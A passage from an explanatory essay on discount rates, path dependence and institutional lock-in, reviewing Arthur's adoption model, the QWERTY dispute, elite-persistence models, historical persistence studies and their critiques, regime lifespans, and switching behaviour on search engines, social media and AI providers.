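0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

The middle term is γ times growth. The last term is negative because money set aside for a deep depression would be especially valuable to people who had become poor. After comparing the result with bond yields, expert opinion and other countries' rules, Freeman and Groom round it up to 2 percent. They add 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project, which gives 3 percent. For "social insurance" projects such as pandemic preparedness, which help most when things go badly, they subtract half a percentage point from the 2 percent, for a rate of 1.5 percent.

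The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for judging US regulations, used rates of 3 and 7 percent, the second based on the average return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent in a November 2023 edition, after real yields on government bonds had fallen. The Trump administration restored the 2003 edition in 2025. Neither edition has a separate term for catastrophe, because both take their main rates from market returns.

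| Rule | Rate for the first 30 years | Value today of 1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK Green Book before the 2026 review | 3.5% | 51,000 |
| UK review, standard projects | 3% | 78,000 |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.5% | 339,000 |
| US, 2023 edition, at a constant 2% | 2% | 138,000 |
| US, 2003 edition, lower rate | 3% | 52,000 |
| US, 2003 edition, higher rate | 7% | 1,200 |

The British rates fall after 30 years, so the values in the first row are close to those in the fifth, which uses a constant 3 percent. The choice between the two American rates in the 2003 edition has a larger effect than anything the British review proposes. It changes the present value of a benefit a century away by a factor of 45.

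The review's social insurance rate would make preparing for an ordinary pandemic look much more worthwhile, but the reasoning behind the rate does not extend to extinction. A vaccine stockpile is valuable in a bad future because poorer survivors will need it, whereas preventing extinction is valuable because it allows all future lives, including those in prosperous futures. For effects more than 125 years away, and for the largest projects, Freeman and Groom recommend analyzing welfare explicitly instead of using a standard discount rate. An analyst would then have to state how much weight future people get and how likely they are to exist.

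## The theory of path dependence and lock-in

Lock-in can keep people in a situation they dislike, even when they know of a better one. Economists first explained this with examples like typewriters, railways and car engines, where nobody has seized power and every buyer makes a sensible choice. They call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones.

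### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983) set out the best-known model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* and published it in a journal in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as people adopt it, because users and engineers learn from experience.

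Suppose one kind of buyer prefers B by 3 units, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If n_A and n_B people have already chosen A and B, this buyer picks A when

0.1 · n_A > 3 + 0.1 · n_B, or n_A − n_B > 30

One kind of buyer prefers technology A, and the other kind prefers its rival by the same amount. As long as neither technology leads by more than 30 purchases, all buyers follow their own taste, and each purchase raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal odds. Once either technology leads by more than 30, both kinds of buyer choose the leader, so its lead keeps growing and the other technology never sells again.

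With an endless supply of buyers, one side is certain to get that far ahead. From any point in the middle range, 61 A-lovers in a row would be enough. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but its chance is the same at every stage, so it must eventually happen. Ordinary random variation produces the required lead much sooner, after 961 buyers on average.

An observer who knows everyone's tastes can calculate the odds but can't predict the winner, because the outcome also depends on the order in which buyers arrive. If buyers who prefer A switch to B when B leads by more than L, and buyers who prefer B switch to A when A leads by more than U, A wins with a probability of about L / (L + U). If L and U are both 30, the odds are even. If the second group prefers B by only 1 unit, U falls to 10 and A wins about three times in four. With 100 buyers of each kind, all 200 buy A if everyone who prefers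 A arrives first, and all 200 buy B if everyone who prefers B arrives first.

In Arthur's model, lock-in depends on technologies improving with use. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so taking the lead makes it less attractive, and the model predicts an even split in such a market. If use makes no difference, chance leads stay small relative to the market. After 10,000 buyers, a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader only 50.5 percent of the market. Even when technologies do improve with use, two competing technologies can both survive if the improvement stops early enough.

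The later a subsidy begins, the larger it must be to win back buyers who prefer B. When A's lead has just reached 31, slightly more than 0.1 units per buyer would be enough. After another 1,000 purchases of A, it would take about 100 units per buyer.

In this version, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also described a case in which all buyers are alike and still end up adopting the worse technology.

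| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 |

The first buyer chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. Over the first 100 buyers, A yields a total of 1,495 units, while B would have yielded 1,885.

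### Pólya's urn

An early lead can last without growing into a monopoly. The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely, much as each sale of a technology can make its next sale more likely. But Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of red balls settles at a random level, with every level between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. One urn might settle at 23 percent red and another at 71 percent, and neither colour takes over.

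Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, gives a formula that explains the difference. Let x be the share of red after n draws and π(x) the chance that the next ball added is red. The share then changes by an average of

(π(x) − x) / (n + 1)

In Pólya's urn, π(x) equals x, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. Each new ball has less effect on the share than the one before, and the share settles at a value determined by chance. In a simple version of Arthur's theory, by contrast, each new buyer asks three earlier buyers what they chose and follows the majority, which makes π(x) equal to 3x² − 2x³. A product with 60 percent of the market then has a 64.8 percent chance of being chosen by the next buyer, so its share tends to grow towards 100 percent.

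A small opposing force can eventually undo the effect of early luck. Pemantle describes an urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other colour. The share of each colour always converges to one half, but halving an imbalance takes about 10^150 times as many draws as have already taken place. An arrangement that will eventually disappear can therefore still be permanent for practical purposes.

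A product's dominance does not prove that it won by luck. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had developed them as far. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) thinks petrol would have won almost every time if history had been rerun, because people could carry it in a can to farms that had no electricity supply. All the rival engines improved with use, but petrol engines gained the most.

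### The QWERTY dispute

David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the theory its most famous example, the layout of the typewriter keyboard. Douglas Puffert recounts the history in a 2008 encyclopedia article on path dependence. The inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys partly to keep an early machine from jamming, and manufacturers soon abandoned that machine. But typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, and students learned QWERTY because offices used it. In the 1930s August Dvorak introduced a layout that was supposedly much faster, but hardly anyone adopted it. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

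The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They traced most of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard to Dvorak himself, who had supervised the US Navy's favourable study of it. They also cited ergonomic research that found an advantage of 2 to 6 percent at most. The design expert Donald Norman later estimated the advantage at about 10 percent. These figures are all far too small to support the ten-day claim.

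Liebowitz and Margolis also had a theoretical objection. *Path Dependence* (1998) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, people later regret a choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. In the third, a better outcome was available at a cost worth paying, and people failed to take it. Only the third is a market failure in their view, and they found no proven case of it in private markets.

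They expect such cases to be rare because a company can profit by preventing an avoidable mistake. Suppose a company owns B in the table above. It could pay the first 20 buyers a total of about 63 units to choose B over A. After that, buyers would choose B without being paid, and the company could charge the next 80 up to 948 units in total. The owner of A could offer discounts too, but B creates more value, so its owner can afford to offer more. Buyers who foresee that many others will follow might choose B even without a discount.

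David replied that his critics had misunderstood the question. Castaldi and Dosi's *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty* quotes his definition of a path-dependent process as one that cannot "shake free" of its history. The definition applies whether the result is good or bad. He rejected third-degree path dependence as incoherent. He had also argued earlier that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. In the example, by contrast, the entrepreneur who owns B has to know the bottom row of the table in advance.

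Later research supports parts of both positions. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay 2011) found strong evidence that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's development. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay 2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient for the needs and machines of their time. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found that subjects in laboratory markets did not stay with inferior products. However, those subjects could switch without giving up years of training or writing off factory machinery.

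So QWERTY shows that history can decide which standard people use, but it is a poor example of a costly mistake. Britain's small coal wagons are a better one. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation. The wagons survived until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. Scott also showed that few customers benefited from small deliveries, which weakens earlier research, cited by Liebowitz and Margolis, that defended the wagons as efficient.

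For existential risk, second-degree path dependence matters at least as much as third-degree, because a society that permanently adopts a terrible institution through an honest mistake loses as much as one that ignored good advice. When people cannot yet tell how an institution will turn out, they have a reason to keep the choice open until they know more.

### Network effects and switching costs

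In Arthur's model, buyers never switch products once they have chosen. In real markets they can, but switching costs and network effects discourage them. A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival product, such as the time spent retraining. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, so someone who switches alone also loses the benefit of using the same product as those who stay.

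In their 2007 survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer explain how switching costs and network effects change competition. Firms compete hard for new customers with low introductory prices, because they can charge more once those customers are locked in. This early competition sometimes protects buyers well enough, but Farrell and Klemperer think it more often favours established firms and makes entry too hard, so they support public policies that encourage compatibility.

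An example shows why people may stay with a service that they would all like to leave. Suppose an old messaging service is worth 5 plus 10 times the share of people who use it. A new one is worth 8 plus 10 times its own share, and switching costs 1. If everyone uses the old service, each person gets 15. If everyone moved, each would get 17 after the cost of switching. But the first person to move alone would get only 7. A move becomes worthwhile for an individual only after 40 percent of people have already moved:

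8 + 10m − 1 > 5 + 10(1 − m), or m > 0.4

Here m is the share that has moved. This threshold suggests several ways out.

A subsidy can get the first 40 percent to switch. Paying each of them just enough to do so costs an average of 1.6 units per member of the whole population, less than the 2 units that each person eventually gains. A single firm could therefore finance the change if it could recover the money later.

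Shared expectations can do the same without any payment. If everyone expects everyone else to switch on a certain date, each person's best choice is to switch too. Sweden changed from driving on the left to the right on one morning in September 1967, which no driver could have done safely a day early. A government can set such a date for a whole country, and private groups sometimes coordinate a switch themselves. Puffert notes that North American railways, which had used six different track widths, agreed on one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile. Spain still has its own width because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

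A converter lets users of one system reach users of another. In the example, people would move one at a time if a converter preserved more than 80 percent of the value of contact with the old network. New customers would also have much less reason to choose the old service, which is why a dominant firm may refuse to allow converters.

New technology can make the threshold irrelevant. A service worth more than 16 to someone who used it alone would attract the first person immediately, and everyone else would follow. Liebowitz and Margolis give the examples of compact discs, which quickly replaced records, and VHS, which overtook Betamax despite starting two years later, largely because VHS tapes could record for longer. Castaldi and Dosi also list radical innovation among the main forces that break lock-in, along with invasion, ideas from abroad and people who refuse to conform.

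### From products to institutions

Most of these escapes depend on someone being able to profit from a better arrangement, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that in politics often nobody can. Nobody owns a better constitution, so nobody can sell it below cost to early adopters. A population might gain enough from a dictator's departure to pay for the dictator's comfortable retirement, but neither side could enforce the contract. The dictator could take the money and stay, or the new government could stop paying. Bad institutions may therefore last much longer than bad products, even when everyone knows about the alternative.

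Castaldi and Dosi add that institutions shape people's expectations and fit together with other institutions, so replacing one may work badly unless the others change too. This makes institutions hard to change, but it does not explain why powerful people would resist a change that made society richer. Two formal models address that question.

### Elites that buy back their power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), distinguish legal power, which comes from constitutions and elections, from actual power, which also comes from money, organisation and force. When an elite loses legal power, it has a reason to invest more in actual power.

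A simplified version of their model shows how far this can go. An elite spends P on lobbying, bribery or private militias. It gets its way if P exceeds the citizens' strength, which varies unpredictably and which democracy raises by a fixed amount b. Let F(x) be the chance that the citizens' strength without democracy is below x, and let G be the value of control to the elite. The elite chooses P to maximise

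F(P − b) · G − P

If x = P − b, this becomes F(x) · G − x − b. The last term does not affect the best choice of x, so the elite spends b more under democracy and keeps the same chance of control.

A modest democratic reform can raise the elite's spending without reducing its control, while a large one can end that control. Suppose F(x) is 1 − e^(−x), so that the citizens' average strength is 1, and control is worth 4. Without democracy, the elite spends 1.39 and gets its way 75 percent of the time. If democracy adds 1 to the citizens' strength, the elite spends 2.39 and still gets its way 75 percent of the time, but its average profit falls from 1.61 to 0.61. If democracy adds 2, the elite would lose money on average by competing, so it gives up.

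Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "captured democracy" for a system in which elections continue but economic policy still favours the old elite. They point to the American South after the Civil War, where slavery had ended and Black men had gained the vote, but white landowners used violence and new voting restrictions to keep control of a cheap workforce.

The exact offset depends on conditions that reformers can try to change. Secret ballots or strict limits on political spending may force the elite to spend more for each unit of actual power, so it buys less. Divisions within the elite also reduce its power. If two families share the gain equally but decide separately how much to contribute, each contributes less because it counts only its own half of the benefit. In the example without democracy, their combined chance of control falls from 75 to 50 percent.

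### Reforms that open the way to others

Rulers may also block a reform they would like because of the changes that would follow. Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study this problem in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, an absolute monarchy could become a constitutional monarchy. The change would make the elite richer but also give power to a middle class that prefers full democracy.

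Suppose the elite receives 10 a year under an absolute monarchy, 12 under a constitutional one and 4 under democracy. If the middle class would take 20 years to turn a constitutional monarchy into a democracy, the elite gains 2 a year for 20 years by reforming, then loses 6 a year forever. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the gain is worth about 30 today and the loss about 110, so the elite refuses to reform. It would accept only if it discounted the future by more than about 7 percent a year. In most of the growth models, people who are more patient are willing to spend more on safety, but in this model more patient rulers are more determined to prevent change.

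Both groups would be better off under a constitutional monarchy than under an absolute one. They keep the absolute monarchy because the middle class cannot commit to stopping at a constitutional one. In this model, an arrangement survives because the alternatives that powerful people prefer would not last. A constitution that reliably ruled out going beyond constitutional monarchy would make the move to it possible, but would also lock it in.

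### Long-lasting and permanent arrangements

In the constitutional model, the monarchy lasts forever because nothing unexpected happens, but real regimes face wars, succession crises and economic shocks. Page points to a theorem about systems that move at random among a finite number of states. If the chances of moving between states stay fixed, and every state can eventually lead to every other, the starting state does not affect the long-run odds of being in any given state.

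For example, suppose a ruling elite has a 1 percent chance of losing power each year, and an elite that has lost power has a 3 percent chance of regaining it each year. In the long run, the elite rules 75 percent of the time, whoever ruled first. After a century, the starting regime has less than 2 percent of its original effect on the odds that the elite is in power.

History can have a permanent effect only if one of the theorem's conditions fails. The probabilities of moving between states may change over time, perhaps because a regime learns to suppress opposition, or some states may be impossible to leave. Extinction is certainly one such state. A tyranny with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year is not, but it would have about an even chance of lasting at least 690,000 years.

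## Historical evidence on how long institutions last

The exit rates in the theory are assumptions, and only historical evidence can show what real rates have been. Economists have mostly studied a related question: whether places differ today because of institutions or events from centuries ago. Simply comparing countries cannot answer it, because courts that protect property may make a country rich, but a country may also have good courts because it is rich enough to afford them. Economists therefore look for historical accidents that gave similar places different institutions.

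### Settler deaths and colonial institutions

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) treats disease as a historical accident that shaped the institutions of 64 former colonies. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, as in New Zealand, and demanded property rights and limits on government. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonial powers more often ran small authoritarian states that extracted wealth. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72 percent of its European settlers died.

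The same diseases were much less dangerous to local adults, who had built up immunity. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 70 to 170 per 1,000 a year, compared with 11 to 13 for local troops. This difference supports the assumption on which the whole estimate depends, that early settlers' death rates affect a country's income today only through the institutions Europeans left behind.

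Acemoglu and colleagues scored modern institutions from 0 to 10 on how safe investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. Settler mortality alone explained 27 percent of the variation in that score. Chile was about 11 times as rich as Nigeria, and their estimate implies that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could increase Nigerian income as much as sevenfold in the long run.

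"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" suggests that extractive institutions survived independence because new rulers inherited them and had little reason to set up restraints on their own power. Much of Latin America kept Spain's monopolies and trade rules for most of the nineteenth century, and local elites collected the proceeds. These elites resemble those in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who keep control after the formal rules change.

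David Albouy challenged the data in a paper with the same main title, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. He found that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates borrowed from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed death rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, including soldiers on campaign. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and property rights was no longer robust. In a 2012 reply, the three economists objected that Albouy had dropped almost 60 percent of their sample, and that limiting the influence of extreme death rates made their results stronger. Random errors in the death rates would not bias the estimated effect of institutions on income. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the errors favour the theory, as Albouy argues.

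### Forced labour in Peru

Countries differ in so many ways that a comparison within one country is often more convincing. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied the mita, a system of forced labour that Spain imposed in 1573. It required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Communities outside the mita's boundary were exempt. Dell used only a stretch of the boundary where both sides had the same altitude and ethnic mix, and where Spanish officials had set similar taxes just before the mita began.

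Spain abolished the mita in 1812. Nearly two centuries later, household consumption was about 25 percent lower on the side of its boundary that had supplied workers. Stunting was also about 6 percentage points more common among children there, in a region where the average was 40 percent.

Dell attributes the difference to land ownership and roads. Spain discouraged large estates inside the mita area because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, landowners with secure property and political connections later lobbied successfully for roads. The mita communities held land in common. Soon after the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles, and land seizures and rebellions followed. Peru broke up the large estates in the 1970s, but the roads remain, and farmers in the old mita districts are still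 more likely to grow food only for themselves.

### Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes

Attitudes might persist even without an institution to maintain them. Voigtländer and Voth (2011), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, tested this by comparing where Germans attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, when many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, with where antisemitism was strongest in the 1920s. Of 299 places with a medieval Jewish community, 218 recorded a pogrom during the plague. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns that had burned their Jews in the fourteenth century, and the Nazi vote share in 1928 was 1.5 times as high.

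For centuries between the two periods, few Jews lived in Germany, so the hatred could not have depended on contact with them. Voigtländer and Voth think families and local culture passed it on in small towns where people rarely married outsiders or moved away. The link disappears in towns that belonged to the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading network, and in towns that later grew quickly, apparently because trade and migration weakened the old attitudes.

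Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, found that the link between medieval pogroms and Nazi votes depends on a few unusual towns. On average, a medieval pogrom was associated with a Nazi vote 1.4 percentage points higher in 1928. With a method that gives outliers less weight, the difference was 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the 16 towns where the Nazi vote most exceeded the model's prediction, 14 were in Bavaria. Lasting regional differences in politics and religion, rather than hatred inherited over six centuries, might explain the pattern.

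In a separate challenge, Joseph Francis used large language models to recode the historical sources and concluded that the results were fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, reply that his recoding contains many errors and that their main conclusions hold even if they accept it. A combined measure of interwar anti-Semitism remains strongly linked to the pogroms. The Bavarian problem remains, however, because Guinnane and Hoffman found that the combined measure also depends on the same few towns. Comparing nearby towns with and without pogroms addresses this problem better, since neighbouring towns usually share a region's politics.

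### Places that resemble their neighbours

A more general criticism of all three studies is that nearby places tend to be alike, so 64 countries may contain much less independent information than 64 coin tosses. To show how misleading this can be, Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" value. The two sets of values were unrelated, but within each set, nearby towns had similar values. A standard test should have found a significant link between the two sets in about 5 percent of trials, but it did so in 38 percent.

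They then reanalysed 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbouring places. Only two effects remained significant at the usual 5 percent level. The table gives the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the published one if there were no true effect.

| Study | With the original method | After correcting for geography |
|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and institutions | Less than 0.1% | 34% |
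| Peru's mita and household consumption | 0.1% | 19% |
| Medieval and modern anti-Semitism | 1.2% | 7% |

The effects may still be real despite these corrections. Conley and Kelly stress that the data may be too weak to measure them, and their method usually divides the map into only four or five large blocks, which makes real effects hard to detect. For Peru, they retested the household survey, which covered about a quarter of the districts, but not the much larger dataset on children's heights. The size of the effects is in doubt as well as their significance. Kelly's earlier *Understanding Persistence* checked 25 studies and found that allowing for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

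In *Persistence*, a survey of the field, Voth accepts that some findings may be spurious but concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should study when it breaks down. His conclusion is reasonable for cases like Peru, where records show how one step led to the next. But the literature cannot establish how often the past has such long effects, because researchers tend to choose places where they already suspect them.

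### Effects that outlive an institution

Even if every result were correct, most of this evidence would show lasting effects rather than lock-in. Peru's mita ended in 1812, but its consequences continued through a series of different arrangements, several of which later governments abolished. A society can therefore get rid of an institution completely and still be poorer because of it centuries later.

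"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" comes closer to measuring whether institutions themselves survive. It finds that limits on rulers' power in 1900 explain 20 percent of the variation in property protection in the late twentieth century. This shows some persistence, but the other 80 percent must come from later changes, other causes, or differences between what the two measures capture.

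### From lifespans to exit rates

If the exit rate, k, is constant, it equals one divided by the average life. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and found an average life of about 19 years, which gives a k of 5.3 percent a year. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found that since the Second World War, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships 15 and single-party regimes 23.

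| Arrangement | Average life | Exit rate | Chance of lasting a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 9 years | 11% | Less than 0.01% |
| Personal dictatorship | 15 years | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| National constitution | 19 years | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Single-party regime | 23 years | 4.3% | 1.3% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because exit rates differ between cases. At a constant 5.3 percent, only 7 percent of constitutions would reach the age of 50. Elkins and colleagues estimate that 19 percent do. Constitutions may become harder to replace as they age, but the same result could arise if some are more durable than others from the start. Suppose half of all constitutions have an exit rate of 10 percent and half have a rate of 2 percent. Then 19 percent reach 50, and nearly all of those have the lower rate. The group's exit rate falls from 6 percent to about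 2 percent, even though each constitution's own rate stays the same.

The end of a regime does not always end oppression. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found that about half of all regime changes under autocracy replaced one autocracy with another. If that share applied to single-party regimes and their successors, the exit rate from autocracy would be about 2.2 percent a year, and the average spell of autocracy would last 46 years instead of 23. The lifespans of constitutions can also understate how long a dictatorship lasts, since a dictator may issue a new constitution without giving up any power.

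### How entrenched regimes have ended

The most common threat to dictators has come from within their own regimes. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. Most of the others gave way to public pressure for democracy or were assassinated. However, a coup may replace a general while leaving the army in charge, so these figures don't measure how long regimes last.

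Modern dictatorships usually survive a ruler's death in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and about nine in ten of their regimes were still in power a year later. Succession seems to cause more trouble when the successor is uncertain. Kokkonen and Sundell found that European monarchs between 1000 and 1800 were less likely to be overthrown where the eldest son automatically inherited the throne.

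Tanisha Fazal found that about a third of the states that have existed since 1816 have disappeared. Force ended most of them, but hardly any after 1945. A cause of collapse such as conquest can thus weaken over time, so the rate at which states disappeared in the nineteenth century may overestimate the rate in the twenty-first.

Revolt and democracy have ended institutions that survived a change of rulers. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Mexican landowners reintroduced forced labour decades after independence and kept it until the revolution of 1910, while in Guatemala it lasted until the country became democratic in 1945.

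Economic failure can also end an institution, though regimes can survive a great deal of it. The mita ended after nearly 240 years, when the silver deposits had run down. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that democracies were about three times as likely to fall after a year of shrinking incomes as after a year of growth. But North Korea's government survived a 1990s famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

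Beliefs are hard to measure under a dictatorship because people have reason to hide them. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Each person who protested made protest safer for others who had privately opposed the regime all along. Stagnating economies and Moscow's decision to stop sending troops to protect its allies also contributed to the revolutions.

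When the causes of collapse are independent, their exit rates add up. Suppose a regime faces a yearly risk of 2 percent from coups and 1 percent each from revolt, conquest and economic failure. It would last 20 years on average. If it eliminated every danger except conquest, it would last 100 years on average, still far from permanent. In practice the causes are connected. A failing economy can provoke a coup, for example, so removing one cause may weaken others. But any argument that a regime could become permanent, with or without AI, has to account for every cause of collapse.

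### Lock-in beyond any observed case

A few institutions have lasted far longer than these averages. The Republic of Venice survived for about 1,100 years before Napoleon ended it in 1797. At an exit rate of 0.6 percent a year, about one state in 700 would last that long by luck, and people are more likely to remember the states that did. Such cases therefore do not prove that anyone has found a way to make a state permanent.

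A record with no failures can also be weaker evidence of permanence than it seems. Przeworski and colleagues counted 32 democracies that had spent a total of 736 years with incomes above about $6,000 per person, in 1985 dollars. None of them fell, and they concluded that such democracies could expect to last forever. But if democracies fail at a constant annual rate k, the chance of no failures in 736 years is e^(−736k). That chance is above 5 percent for any k up to about 0.4 percent, so the record is compatible with an average life of only 250 years.

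The historical record is too small to provide the evidence needed for much longer lifespans. Even if 200 states had existed for the 5,000 years since the first ones arose, and none had collapsed, those million state-years would only rule out annual exit rates above about three in a million. Real states have collapsed many times, but their lifespans are poor evidence about a regime with no mortal rulers, no foreign rivals and no soldiers who could disobey.

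## Lock-in on digital platforms and in AI systems now in use

Researchers can study lock-in on digital products with experiments, in which they pay people to leave a product and record whether they come back. These experiments reveal little about how long a government could last, because anyone can abandon a search engine in a few minutes. But they can separate the reasons why people stay, which historians can rarely do because they have to compare places long after the event.

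### Paying people to change search engine

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, though its rivals are free and a click away. People may stay because Google is better, because switching is a nuisance, because they never think about it, or because they underestimate the alternatives. To measure each cause in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches for two months. Of the 1,461 who finished the study, 96 percent had been Google users.

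One randomly chosen group of Google users had to pick a default search engine and got step-by-step help in changing the setting. Only 1.2 percent switched to Microsoft's Bing, so the effort of switching does not explain why the others stayed with Google.

Another group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose a search engine again without payment. Of those offered $10, 58 percent switched, and a third of the switchers chose to keep Bing. Two weeks of use had closed about a third of the gap between their ratings of the two engines, and 66 percent of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected. Many Google users, then, preferred Google partly because they had never tried Bing.

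A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches was 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. The exit rate was therefore about 34 percent in the first week but only about 4 percent a week from the third week on. As with constitutions, the rate may have fallen because the people most likely to leave left first. Of the people who still used Bing at the end, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

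Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and found that switching costs were negligible, but that 34 percent of users never thought about the choice. Most people prefer Google, but often only slightly. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid only $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. But the participants were paid survey takers, who may be unusually willing to change their habits for a few dollars.

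### Using an app while wishing it did not exist

Social media, unlike a search engine, is more useful to people when their friends use it too, so they can be stuck on a platform even when they know the alternatives and think about them often. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with more than 1,000 US college students in 2023 (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025).

Bursztyn and colleagues first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participants at the same university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to leave together. The answers could affect real payments, and the researchers told students that the mass deactivation would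 go ahead if two thirds of their university signed up.

| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If the others stay | $55 | $47 |
| If the others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Leaving alone was therefore $79 worse for that user than leaving with everyone else. The usual way of valuing a product, by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up, can thus produce a large positive number for something that makes them worse off.

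This trap is harder to escape than the coordination problems in the theory of network effects. After Sweden switched to driving on the right, nobody had a reason to go back to the left. But students still wanted $39 to give up TikTok when others had been asked to leave as well, so many would be tempted to return even if everyone left together. An agreement to leave would therefore need to be enforced. The $39 may overstate the temptation, because students knew that some of the others would refuse to leave.

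In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same team reports that fear of missing out was the main reason people gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. It was the main reason for 76 percent of these users on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok, and addiction mattered less. As a check, the team asked students about map apps, which have no social side, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them.

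The evidence is stronger for the existence of a trap than for its size. The figure for Instagram is only $6, and fewer than half of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on TikTok, yet only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some people may like a shared four-week break without wanting the app to disappear. Students may also care more than older adults about what their peers do.

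### How often buyers change AI supplier

Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins. In this respect, AI chatbots are more like search engines than social networks. Korinek and Vipra still expect users' inertia to protect a dominant firm.

Switching costs grow as people use an AI system. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that a user's past conversations, and the personalisation built on them, do not move easily to another provider. Companies have more to redo if they switch, because they give AI coding tools access to their software, write instructions that suit one model, and build tests around how it behaves. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to outside tools and data, remove some of this work. But *Token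 Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that logins, settings and stored work still tie customers to a provider, so switching can become harder even as prices fall.

Companies seem to stay with their model providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Military regimes end at about the same yearly rate of 11 percent. If the rate stayed constant, the average customer would stay for about nine years, which is longer than this market has existed.

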